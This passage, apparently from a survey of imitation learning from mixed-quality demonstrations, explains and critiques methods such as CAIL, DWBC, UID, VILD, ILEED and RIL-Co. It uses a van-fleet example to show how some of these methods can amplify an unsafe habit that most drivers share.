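The chain rule shows which steps gain weight. Suppose the inner loss is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\ell_i$ is the imitation loss on step $i$. Then

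$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i}=-\mu\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta')^{\top}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_\tau).$$

A step's weight rises if imitating the step moves the parameters in a direction that improves agreement with the ranking, and falls if it moves them in a direction that worsens it, so even a step that nobody ranked gets a weight.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never increases if the learning rate is small enough and the two gradients point in similar directions. With a constant $C\ge0$, the alignment condition is

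$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,w_{\tau+1})\;\ge\;C\,\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,w_{\tau+1})\big\|^2 .$$

In the proof, the algorithm skips any update that fails the condition, so the guarantee holds partly by construction. If imitation and ranking kept conflicting, the outer loss wouldn't rise, but the policy wouldn't improve either. By a second theorem, the smallest squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights over $T$ iterations shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A vanishing gradient identifies the best weights only if the outer loss is convex in them, and there is no reason to expect that with a neural network.

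Zhang and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) as the imitation method in their experiments. AIRL is related to GAIL, but its discriminator contains an estimate of the reward. Summing this estimate over a trajectory gives an estimated return. If the estimated returns put two ranked trajectories in the wrong order, the outer loss adds a penalty roughly equal to the difference between those returns.

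*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) tests CAIL on two simulated tasks, Reacher and Ant, and on a bottle-moving task with a simulated and a real robot arm. Each task had 200 demonstrations, ten of which (5%) were ranked. On Reacher and Ant, a fully trained policy and four earlier versions of it each supplied a fifth of the data. The researchers made the robot-arm demonstrations by hand, and these ranged from nearly optimal movements to collisions with an obstacle. The returns and success rates below come from the paper's appendix.

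| Method | Reacher, return | Ant, return | Simulated arm, success | Real arm, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | 100% | 100% |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | 100% | 83% |
| AIRL, no weights | −25.9 | 3,016 | 87% | 33% |
| GAIL, no weights | −60.9 | 998 | 31% | 20% |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | 0% | 0% |
| Optimal demonstrations | −4.3 | 4,787 | | |

CAIL had the highest return on all four tasks, but its lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on Ant (p = 0.14) or on the simulated arm (p = 0.10). On the other two tasks, Zhang and colleagues report a significant lead over T-REX and AIRL as the closest competitors, although 2IWIL's return was closer to CAIL's on both. CAIL's lead over 2IWIL on those two tasks is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is probably significant too. The comparison also put 2IWIL at a disadvantage, because it needs real confidence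 scores and Zhang and colleagues gave it evenly spaced numbers derived from the ranking, from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst.

T-REX learns a reward function from ranked trajectories and then trains a policy on that reward. It received the same ten ranked trajectories as CAIL, but ten were too few for this method. On Reacher, T-REX's score improved from about −84 with two ranked trajectories to −27 with all 200, while CAIL scored −8.0 with two and −7.8 with all 200. CAIL also imitates the unranked demonstrations, so it needs the ranking only to adjust the demonstrations' weights.

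The result with two ranked trajectories means that less labeling is needed, but also that a single comparison can shift the weights of 200 demonstrations. A ranking shows only which trip was better, not by how much or why. On the robot arms, a collision lowered a demonstration's rank because dropping the bottle or moving the obstacle incurred a 2,000-point penalty and ended the trial, while a nearly perfect run scored about −31. A ranking of the vans' trips by finishing time would include no such penalty.

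When CAIL uses AIRL as its imitation method, the learner has to practice in the environment, and one run on the real arm took about 39 hours. CAIL's learning rates also need tuning.

### Resemblance to a reference set

The fleet manager may trust a few drivers completely and know nothing about the rest. Xu and colleagues designed discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC) for this case. It learns entirely offline from a small expert reference set $\mathcal{D}_e$ and a large unlabeled set $\mathcal{D}_o$ of unknown quality.

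The unlabeled logs contain both good and bad driving, so they can't serve as examples of bad driving. If we train a discriminator $d(s,a)$ to output 1 on the reference set and 0 on the unlabeled logs, and use its output as the weight, a discriminator that succeeds will give every unlabeled trip a weight of 0, including the excellent ones.

Positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of statistics for exactly this kind of data, offers a correction. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the unlabeled steps is expert behavior. Subtracting that share's contribution from the loss on the unlabeled logs leaves the loss on the non-expert remainder, which nobody has labeled. The objective becomes

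$$\min_d\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}\left[-\log d\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_o}\left[-\log(1-d)\right]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}\left[-\log(1-d)\right].$$

Write $p_e$ and $p_o$ for the distributions of steps in the two sets. Minimizing the objective separately for each step gives

$$d^*(s,a)=\frac{\eta\,p_e(s,a)}{p_o(s,a)}.$$

This has the same form as the confidence score of Wu and colleagues, with $\eta$ in place of $\alpha$ and the reference drivers in place of the optimal policy. In the earlier van example, clean passes were 50% of the logs and 76% of the optimal driver's steps, and $\alpha$ was 0.59. A discriminator trained on a reference set from that driver would score a clean pass at $0.59\times0.76/0.50=0.90$, as the graders did, so in the ideal case a few trusted trips can replace all the grading.

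Xu and colleagues also give the discriminator the log-probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action. In their example, the reference set covers only the ends of expert trajectories, while the unlabeled set contains the beginnings. The early states look nothing like the reference set, so a discriminator given only states and actions has difficulty recognizing expert steps among them. A policy that has partly learned the expert's behavior can help by assigning those steps a high probability. The policy and discriminator therefore train together, and an improvement in either helps the other.

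Xu and colleagues derive the weights by asking how the policy would have to change to make the discriminator's loss as large as possible, a worst-case training scheme meant to make the discriminator more robust. The extra loss term that results turns out to be a form of weighting:

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}k-\dfrac{\eta}{d\,(1-d)} & \text{for steps in the reference set,}\\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{1-d} & \text{for unlabeled steps,}\end{cases}$$

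where $k\ge1$ is a factor that the engineer tunes. The output $d$ is clipped to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so an unlabeled step has a weight of at least 1.11 and at most 10. The worst step in the logs therefore counts a ninth as much as the best and never drops out. If four fifths of the unlabeled steps scored 0.1 and the rest 0.9, the bad steps would still carry 31% of the total weight on the unlabeled logs.

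The engineer has to choose the share $\eta$, and the weights are sensitive to it. With the correct value of 0.59, clean passes score 0.9 and get nine times the weight of wrong turns. If the engineer guesses half that value, the ideal scores are also halved, so clean passes score 0.45 and their weight falls to 1.8, only 1.6 times that of wrong turns.

Xu and colleagues report higher returns and faster training than the methods they compared. Later work has found weaknesses in the discriminator. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) points out that unlabeled data are usually much easier to collect than expert data, and that the discriminator learns a biased boundary when unlabeled data far outnumber expert data. It adds a regularization term to counteract this bias.

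Better training doesn't stop a discriminator from confusing unfamiliar behavior with bad behavior. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) notes that weights based on the expert's distribution are small for every step outside it, so the policy learns mainly from the few expert demonstrations and wastes much good data. It proposes weights based on advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in the same state. For example, DWBC would give a low weight to a van driver who handles a flooded road well if no reference driver ever met a flood. Advantage weights would compare the driver's actions with other actions on the flooded road.

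For the question of safety, resemblance has one benefit that a ranking by return lacks. If the trusted drivers never run red lights, running one gets a low score however much time it saves. But the same score goes to anything else the trusted drivers didn't do, and if the manager picked them for punctuality, their own violations become part of the standard. (The discriminator can also be trained with unsafe trips as its reference set, a variant that needs examples of harm.)

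### When no demonstration is trusted

Without a reference set, adversarial methods can still compare the logs with the learner. Wang, Du and Xu call their version UID. It assumes that the learner already matches some share $b$ of the logs, and it directs training at the remainder. With $p$ for the logs and $p_\pi$ for the learner, the remainder follows

$$(1-b)\,p_{\text{rest}}=p-b\,p_\pi .$$

DWBC uses the same kind of subtraction to find the bad part of the logs. In UID, the subtraction removes what the learner already does, and the discriminator rewards the learner for behaving like the rest. The resulting version of GAIL, with $D$ now close to 1 on the demonstrations, has the objective

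$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\min\Big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log D\right]-b\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\left[\log D\right]\Big\}+b\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\left[\log(1-D)\right].$$

The inner minimum with zero prevents the subtraction from changing the term's sign. Wu and colleagues similarly had to prevent their estimated risk from going negative.

UID relies on learners starting out bad. An untrained policy resembles the worst demonstrations, so early in training the subtraction removes those and leaves the good ones to imitate. This screening is temporary. Wang, Du and Xu prove that the objective reaches its optimum only when the learner matches the whole mixture, good and bad. They describe UID as a curriculum in which the learner copies good demonstrations first and gradually covers the others. The higher returns they measured presumably depend on stopping training before the learner matches all the demonstrations.

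Measurements of the discriminator fit this account. GAIL's discriminator treated most non-optimal demonstrations as optimal, while UID's distinguished the two. UID's accuracy on the optimal demonstrations then fell during training, which let the non-optimal ones influence the learner more. UID beat plain GAIL in all six comparisons (three simulated tasks, each with two kinds of flawed demonstrations), and four of the differences were statistically significant. It also performed best of five methods on a simulated nut-assembly task with ten human demonstrations, only three of which counted as optimal.

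UID can detect incompetence. A lost van driver, for example, drives somewhat like an untrained policy. Because a driver who speeds through a red light with perfect control doesn't resemble an untrained policy, the subtraction would leave this driver's steps among those to imitate from the start.

Wang, Xu and colleagues had earlier derived weights for GAIL proportional to the exponential of the advantage, which they estimated from the policy and the discriminator. Wang, Du and Xu compared this method with UID on Ant while reducing the share of optimal demonstrations from 50% to about 17%. The older method did best at 50%, but below 25% it performed about as well as GAIL without weights. At that point, the models that estimate the weights are also learning from mostly bad data.

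### Agreement with the policy being learned

In an offline setting, the policy itself can supply the weights. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, consider an expert who acts optimally except for a small probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step. Even rare mistakes accumulate, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, only 12% of demonstrations are still free of mistakes after 20 steps.

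Their method starts with ordinary behavioral cloning. It then trains a new policy on the same data, weighting each step by the probability that the old policy gives to the recorded action:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\right].$$

The new policy replaces the old one, and the procedure repeats. Each policy is an average of $K$ networks trained on separate parts of the data. Sasaki and Yamashina used five networks and five rounds, which takes 25 times as much computation as behavioral cloning, but the method requires no labels, no reference set and no interaction with the environment.

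An example with two actions shows how the weights develop. Suppose the drivers in the logs stop at a certain light 60% of the time and drive on 40% of the time. If $p(a|s)$ is the share of each action in the data, the policy that maximizes the objective is proportional to $p(a|s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$. The first round reproduces $p$, and round $m$ gives a policy proportional to $p^m$. Over five rounds, the probability of stopping rises from 60% to 69%, 77%, 84% and 88%. More rounds would push it toward 100%.

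This calculation doesn't depend on which action is better, so the method amplifies bad behavior when it is in the majority. If 60% of the drivers had run the light, the policy would run it 88% of the time after five rounds, compared with 60% under plain behavioral cloning. Sasaki and Yamashina list this amplification among the method's limitations, and Xu and colleagues object to the method for the same reason.

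Wang, Du and Xu saw the reversal on Ant, where the method clearly beat behavioral cloning with 50% optimal demonstrations but did worse than behavioral cloning with less than 25%. The non-optimal demonstrations came from three different policies. If each supplied an equal share, the optimal policy stops being the largest single source at 25%, which may be why the reversal came there and not at 50%.

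With continuous actions such as steering angles, bad actions can also get higher weights than good ones despite being a minority, because the weight is a probability density, which is higher where actions cluster tightly. Suppose 70% of the steering actions in a situation are good, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and 30% are bad, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The peak density of the bad actions is then about four times that of the good ones. Sasaki and Yamashina name sharply peaked bad behavior as another cause of drift. In their experiments, the results were worst when the faulty expert always made the same mistake of outputting exactly zero, and better when the mistakes were random.

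The method works well when mistakes are random, because random mistakes rarely match each other. Sasaki and Yamashina compared it with other methods on three simulated tasks in which the mistakes were uniformly random actions. Returns are scaled so that 1 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from noisy demonstrations | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
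| 2IWIL | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| IC-GAIL | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| T-REX | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| GAIL | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The method matched the expert on all three tasks. 2IWIL did too, but it used confidence labels and practice in the environment. Part of the improvement over behavioral cloning comes from averaging several networks. In a separate test on four tasks, a single cloned network had an average return of 0.20, five networks averaged together had 0.44, and the full method had 0.75.

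The weight $\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$ reflects how common an action is among those recorded in the same state. If careful drivers never enter a residential street at 90 km/h, every recorded action in that state comes from a reckless driver. These actions agree with one another, so they get a high weight even if only one driver in fifty is reckless.

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, train a classifier with a symmetric loss, meaning that the loss values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. They prove that such a loss makes imitation robust to noisy demonstrations, and they combine it with pseudo-labeling, which uses a classifier's own predictions as labels. The method needs no extra labels, but Zhang and colleagues note that methods of this kind still require more optimal than non-optimal demonstrations.

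### Properties of the movement

A recording can also show signs of a demonstration's quality without being compared with those of other drivers. People who aren't used to controlling a robot hesitate, overshoot and correct themselves, and this shows in the path of the robot's hand. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) proposes ranking demonstrations by these signs, without training any model.

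They take the position of the hand, $x(t)$, in three dimensions over $T$ time steps and apply a discrete Fourier transform, which breaks the path down into slow and fast oscillations. The squared size of each component is its power. The metric $W$ adds up the power over all frequencies $\Omega$ and all three dimensions $j$:

$$W=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{\Omega}\left|X_j(\Omega)\right|^2,\qquad X_j(\Omega)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_j(t)\,e^{-i\Omega t}.$$

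Sojib and colleagues treat a low $W$ as a sign of smooth, expert movement. They sort the demonstrations by $W$ and discard a fixed share with the highest values, so each whole trajectory effectively gets a weight of one or zero.

The main experiments used two simulated tasks, placing a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each task had 300 demonstrations from Robomimic, a standard dataset, and 300 from Layman2, which 15 non-experts recorded. The table shows how often a policy succeeded after training on all the demonstrations, on the half with the best quality labels, and on the half with the lowest $W$.

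| Demonstrations | All | Best half by labels | Best half by $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, can | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robomimic, nut | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Layman2, can | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Layman2, nut | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

These policies received the state of the simulation as numbers. Filtering helped less when the input was camera images. Success rose from 0.05 to 0.21 on the Layman2 can task and fell from 0.87 to 0.85 on the Robomimic nut task. Ranking a dataset took 10 seconds, compared with 5 and 6 hours for two learning-based methods.

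Sojib and colleagues also worked with five residents of a retirement facility, who each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of a robot arm opening a microwave. The researchers fine-tuned $\pi0.5$, a general-purpose robot model, on each person's demonstrations. Using $W$ to discard 40% of the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 0.15 to 0.38. The rate rose for all five participants, although each result comes from only 20 trials.

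The metric clearly helps, but probably not for the reason that Sojib and colleagues give. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, the total power over all frequencies can be computed without the transform:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{\Omega}\left|X_j(\Omega)\right|^2=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|x(t)\right\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so a smooth path and a jerky path that visit the same points in different orders have the same $W$. The metric grows with the length of the recording and with the hand's distance from the origin. Doubling the length at the same average squared distance quadruples $W$, or doubles it under conventions that divide the power by $T$. To measure smoothness, the metric would have to count only the high frequencies or give them extra weight.

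Duration may well be a good sign of skill in these data, since the Layman2 demonstrations are longer and full of trial and error. Sojib and colleagues found that $W$ preserved quality better than either path length or jerk, a measure of abrupt changes in acceleration. They didn't compare $W$ with duration alone, which would show whether the Fourier transform adds anything.

On either reading, $W$ measures how efficiently someone moved. By design, it doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, and Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that smooth failures can pass the filter. They also limit their claims to honest mistakes, excluding demonstrations recorded to mislead the robot. For the vans, a similar metric would flag a driver who gets lost and doubles back, but running a red light would tend to improve the score because it shortens the trip and avoids a stop.

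*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* bases its feasibility weights on another property of the movement, whether the learner's body can carry it out. CAIL assumes that demonstrators and learner obey the same dynamics, which is not true of logs from a mixed fleet. A simple way to estimate feasibility would be to have a simulated learner try to get from each recorded state to the next, and to lower the weight according to how far it misses.

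A feasibility weight can prevent harm that doesn't appear in the logs. Suppose a sports car in the fleet approaches a stop line at 20 meters per second and brakes at 9 m/s². It needs about 22 meters to stop. A loaded van that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs 40 meters, so if it copies the sports car and starts braking 22 meters before the line, it enters the junction at about 13 meters per second, or 48 km/h. A low feasibility score correctly removes this demonstration, which was safe for the sports car but would be dangerous for the van to copy. But the van can easily drive through a red light at a steady speed, so a demonstration of that keeps its full weight.

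## Reliability of a demonstrator

The fleet's logs usually also record who drove each trip. If a driver makes many mistakes, all of that driver's trips deserve less trust, even those that look fine on their own. Some methods therefore use the drivers' identities to estimate how reliable each driver is, without any grades, rankings or trusted examples. Identities alone don't reveal who drives well, so these methods also assume that all drivers aim at the same correct behavior and miss it at random.

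### VILD: the correct action plus noise

Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, call their method VILD. In their model, driver $k$ first picks an intended action $a$ from the optimal policy and then carries out a noisy version of it, $u$:

$$a\sim\pi^*(a|s),\qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(a,\,C_k).$$

The logs contain only the driver's actual actions $u$, not the intended ones. The covariance $C_k$ measures how widely the actual actions scatter around the intended ones, and VILD treats a smaller covariance as greater expertise. $C_k$ doesn't depend on the state, so VILD can't represent a driver who is good on motorways but poor at parking.

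The simplest way to fit this model is supervised learning of the policy and the covariances together. Tangkaratt and colleagues found that this withstood poor demonstrations better than behavioral cloning but still suffered from compounding error. VILD therefore learns a reward function $r(s,a)$ and trains the policy on it by reinforcement learning, which took up to five million steps of practice in their experiments.

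During training, VILD keeps guessing which action each driver intended. The best guess has the distribution

$$q(a|s,u,k)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(r(s,a)-\tfrac12\,(u-a)^{\top}C_k^{-1}(u-a)\right).$$

The reward term pulls the guess toward actions that currently seem good, and the other term toward the recorded action. Suppose the learned reward for speed on a residential street is $-(a-30)^2/8$, which peaks at 30 km/h, and a driver was recorded at 36 km/h. If this driver's noise has a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the average guess is 30.2 km/h, so VILD treats the extra speed as a slip. If the standard deviation is 1 km/h, the average guess is 34.8 km/h, so VILD treats most of the extra speed as intended and adjusts the reward to favor it.

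The covariance also determines how much each driver influences the reward. VILD samples drivers with a probability $\tilde p_k$ that grows with the inverse of their covariance, and multiplies each contribution by $\min(p_k/\tilde p_k,\,1)$, where $p_k$ is the driver's share of the data. On average, a driver's influence is therefore $\min(p_k,\tilde p_k)$. If two drivers have equal amounts of data and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the steadier driver's influence stays at 0.5, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.04.

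*VILD* by Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), an earlier version of the paper, lists returns on four simulated tasks. The ten demonstrators shared one trained policy and differed only in the noise the researchers added. This noise either was Gaussian with a fixed size or varied with time and the size of the action, as it does in human movement. The last column gives the best compared method that ignores differences in demonstration quality.

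| Task and noise | VILD, drivers drawn by expertise | VILD, drivers drawn equally | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, fixed | 4,559 | 1,848 | 1,244 |
| HalfCheetah, varying | 4,394 | 1,159 | 2,664 |
| Ant, fixed | 3,719 | 1,426 | 1,417 |
| Ant, varying | 3,396 | 1,072 | 1,357 |
| Walker2d, fixed | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,795 |
| Walker2d, varying | 3,115 | 1,244 | 1,041 |
| Humanoid, fixed | 3,781 | 4,840 | 4,274 |
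| Humanoid, varying | 4,600 | 3,610 | 4,212 |

On tasks other than Humanoid, most of the improvement comes from giving noisy demonstrators less influence. VILD also ranked the demonstrators accurately, although it misjudged the size of the noise for the worst ones. In the 2020 paper, it still learned well when the researchers altered the optimal policy's parameters instead of its actions. It also did well on a reaching task with about 5,000 steps of crowdsourced human data.

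### ILEED: skill that varies with the situation

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let expertise vary with the state. Their method, ILEED, gives driver $i$ an expertise $e_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 and assumes that the driver follows

$$\pi_i(a|s)=e_i(s)\,\pi^*(a|s)+\frac{1-e_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. At $e_i(s)=1$ the driver follows the optimal policy, and at 0 the driver picks actions blindly. For continuous actions such as steering angles, lower expertise widens the distribution around the optimal actions instead.

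The expertise comes from two lists of numbers. One, $f(s)$, describes which skills a state calls for, and the other, $\omega_i$, describes how good the driver is at each skill. The expertise is the sigmoid of their product:

$$e_i(s)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big).$$

ILEED adjusts the policy, the skills and the state descriptions together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. It works entirely offline.

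Beliaev and colleagues give an example with two demonstrators and three actions. In a state that needs only the second skill, the optimal policy takes the actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first demonstrator's value for this skill is −1.79, which the sigmoid turns into an expertise of 0.14. ILEED then predicts probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which match this demonstrator's actual behavior. The second demonstrator is expert at this skill but weak at the first. In states where one of them is weak, behavioral cloning averages the two and chooses the best action 60% of the time, while ILEED recovers the optimal 80%.

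ILEED has no explicit weights, but its gradient contains one. Differentiating the log-probability of a recorded action with respect to the policy's parameters gives

$$\nabla\log\pi_i(a|s)=w\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s),\qquad w=\frac{e_i(s)\,\pi(a|s)}{e_i(s)\,\pi(a|s)+(1-e_i(s))/|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $w$ is the probability that the action came from the optimal policy rather than a blind pick. This makes it a confidence score in the sense of Wu and colleagues, computed without labels. For the weak demonstrator above, $w$ is 0.29 for the best action and 0.05 for each of the others. Because $\pi(a|s)$ comes from the policy being learned, an action also gets more weight if that policy is already likely to take it.

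The data don't always determine how expert a demonstrator is. A driver who chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 could be following that policy perfectly, or could have an expertise of 0.7 and be following a policy that always takes the first action. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the optimal policy uniquely if it knows the correct state descriptions and these are sufficiently interlinked, but in practice it has to learn the descriptions.

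ILEED did best in 21 of 23 settings. Its most striking result was in a small grid world with moving obstacles, where one demonstrator in ten followed a trained policy 99% of the time and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. Behavioral cloning scored 0.18 out of a possible 1, and ILEED scored 0.91. In a separate test, an agent had to solve three tasks in a row, and each of three demonstrators was good at only one. When the demonstrators acted almost randomly on the other two tasks, the best demonstrator scored 0.44 and ILEED scored 0.70, but a version of ILEED that gave each demonstrator one fixed expertise level scored 0.19. Of the four experiments, only this one used state-dependent expertise, which brought no improvement in the others.

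Results with human data were more modest. Six people each recorded 50 demonstrations of a robot arm placing a square nut on a rod. An earlier study had sorted them into three pairs by skill. The table compares ILEED's success rates with those of BC-RNN, a version of behavioral cloning whose network retains information from earlier steps.

| Demonstrations | People | BC-RNN | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
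| Worse | 2 | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 2 | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 2 | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 4 | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 4 | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 4 | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All | 6 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED gains 7 to 8 points with two people of similar skill, 3 to 4 with four people, and nothing with all six. If the gain came from telling good demonstrators from bad ones, it should be largest where skill varies most. Larger datasets may leave less room for improvement, but the human results are still weak evidence that scoring demonstrators caused the gain. A test on chess endgames supports the scores themselves. ILEED ranked five groups of players correctly by rating without knowing the ratings, although its scores ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

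### When most drivers share a violation

Both models work because random mistakes rarely match each other. But people who speed do so every time, and in much the same way as each other.

For example, suppose a van on a clear residential street with a 30 km/h limit can drive at 20, 30 or 45 km/h. Five drivers supply equal amounts of data. Anna and Ben always drive at 30, while Carl, Dora and Emil always drive at 45. ILEED searches for the policy and the five expertise scores that maximize the average log-probability of the recorded choices. The table shows the three main candidate policies, each with its best-fitting expertise scores.

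| Inferred correct policy | Anna and Ben | Carl, Dora and Emil | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 45 | 0 | 1 | −0.44 |
| Always 30 | 1 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 30 in 40% of cases, 45 in 60% | 1 | 1 | −0.67 |

The first row fits best. It predicts the three speeders' choices perfectly and treats the two careful drivers, Anna and Ben, as choosing at random, although their choices never vary. Each of their choices then has a probability of one third, so the average log-likelihood is $\tfrac25\ln\tfrac13=-0.44$. A van trained this way always speeds, while one trained by plain behavioral cloning would speed 60% of the time. Behavioral cloning also drifts toward the majority when it reweights its own data.

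If Carl, Dora and Emil had instead picked among the three speeds at random, the best fit would be "always 30", with Anna and Ben scoring 1 and the others 0. Plain behavioral cloning would still exceed the speed limit in 20% of cases. ILEED therefore corrects the errors of a bad majority when they are random, but amplifies them when most demonstrators make the same ones.

The amplification disappears when there are six or more speeds to choose from. Treating two drivers as random then fits the demonstrations too poorly, and the 40–60 mixture fits best. All five drivers score 1, and the van speeds as often as it does under plain cloning. No speeder scores below a careful driver, with or without the amplification.

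If the model gives each driver a single expertise score for all states, even the only driver who speeds can get a perfect score. Suppose the street makes up a tenth of everyone's driving, only Emil speeds there, and all five drivers agree elsewhere. Lowering Emil's score would make his good driving elsewhere less probable under the model. The best fit therefore gives him a score of 1, and the van copies his speeding on the street one time in five.

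VILD can make the same mistake with continuous speeds. In a simplified version, there is a single correct speed and each driver's speed varies with a standard deviation of 1 km/h. The best fit puts the correct speed at 45 km/h and estimates a standard deviation of 1 km/h for the three speeders and about 15 km/h for the careful drivers, Anna and Ben. When updating the reward, VILD would then draw one of those two in only 0.3% of cases. The full method has a more flexible reward, so it could also rate both speeds highly and treat every driver as an expert.

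Experiments suggest that VILD has trouble with consistent errors, though the errors tested were not specifically unsafe. In their later paper on robust imitation, Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD on non-expert data from less trained policies, with no added noise. It did poorly even when only about a tenth of the data was non-expert, but much better on a second dataset whose errors were Gaussian. They conjecture that a poor policy may repeat the same action steadily, which violates VILD's assumption that errors are Gaussian. This explanation fits both results.

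Other researchers have made the same criticism. *Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning* (2022) warns that methods built for an assumed noise distribution may fail completely when the noise doesn't follow it, and *DIDA* (2024) says that existing methods for noisy expert data handle only small amounts of noise or a single type. Random errors are still a common test. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tests a method's robustness on the video game BeamRider by replacing demonstrators' actions with random ones. The score fell only from 11,453 to 10,735 when half the actions were replaced. We can infer little from this about how the method would handle a habit that demonstrators share.

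### Robust imitation with a good majority

The paper on robust imitation also proposes RIL-Co, a method that makes no assumption about the form of the errors. It evaluates steps regardless of who produced them, but it does assume that experts produced more than half the data.

The reason for this condition lies in how RIL-Co trains its classifier. The classifier learns to tell the demonstrations, of which a share $\alpha$ is expert, from a comparison set. A share $\lambda$ of the comparison set is non-expert demonstrations and the rest is the learner's own behavior, of which a share $\kappa$ matches the expert. With a symmetric loss, Tangkaratt and colleagues show that

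$$\text{risk on the mixed data}=\big(\alpha-\kappa(1-\lambda)\big)\times\text{risk on cleanly separated data}+\text{constant}.$$

The factor in front is the expert share of the demonstrations, $\alpha$, minus the expert share of the comparison set. As long as it is positive, a classifier trained on the mixed data learns to separate expert from non-expert steps as it would if they were already sorted. RIL-Co sets $\lambda=0.5$, so expert steps make up at most half the comparison set, and any $\alpha$ above one half keeps the factor positive. With $\alpha=0.4$, the factor reaches zero when 80% of the learner's behavior is expert. Above 80%, the factor is negative and the classifier learns to treat expert steps as non-expert.

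Nobody has labeled the non-expert demonstrations, so RIL-Co trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data. Each classifier gives the other the steps it rates lowest, which reduces the risk that a classifier reinforces its own mistakes.

On four simulated tasks, RIL-Co performed best at nominal noise rates of 20, 30 and 40%, but GAIL tended to do better on clean data. Non-experts supplied at most 7,500 of 17,500 steps, or 43%, so the experiments met RIL-Co's condition that most of the data come from experts.

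The condition protects the vans less than it seems to. The theory defines experts as the demonstrators with the higher expected reward, but the algorithm has no access to rewards. If three drivers in five speed, the equation holds equally well with the speeders as the "experts" and $\alpha=0.6$. Under the theorem, a learner whose behavior is a mixture of the two groups' behavior should then end up speeding.

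### Breaking the tie

A defender of these methods can answer that a fleet doesn't have to rely on drivers' identities alone. Tangkaratt and colleagues say that learning is relatively easy when experts supply confidence scores, rankings or a few good demonstrations, and that VILD is for cases without such help. With the five drivers, a small amount of this help can be enough.

If the fleet manager knows that Carl and Dora speed and fixes their expertise on the street at 0, the policy "always 45" drops to −0.88, because four drivers now have to be treated as random under it. "Always 30" stays at −0.66 and wins. If the manager knew only about Carl, the two policies would tie exactly. Vouching for Anna, by fixing her expertise at 1, also rules out "always 45", because her recorded choices would be impossible under that policy. "Always 30" then wins by only 0.01, and if there were a fourth speed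 to choose from, the 40–60 mixture would fit better. Trusting one driver doesn't imply distrusting the others, so a model of this kind may learn both habits.

Using Anna's trips as a reference set makes more effective use of the same trust. The ideal discriminator of Xu and colleagues then gives speeding a score of 0, no matter how many drivers speed. This is the strongest form of the reply, and it shows that an unsafe majority is mainly a problem for methods without outside evidence.

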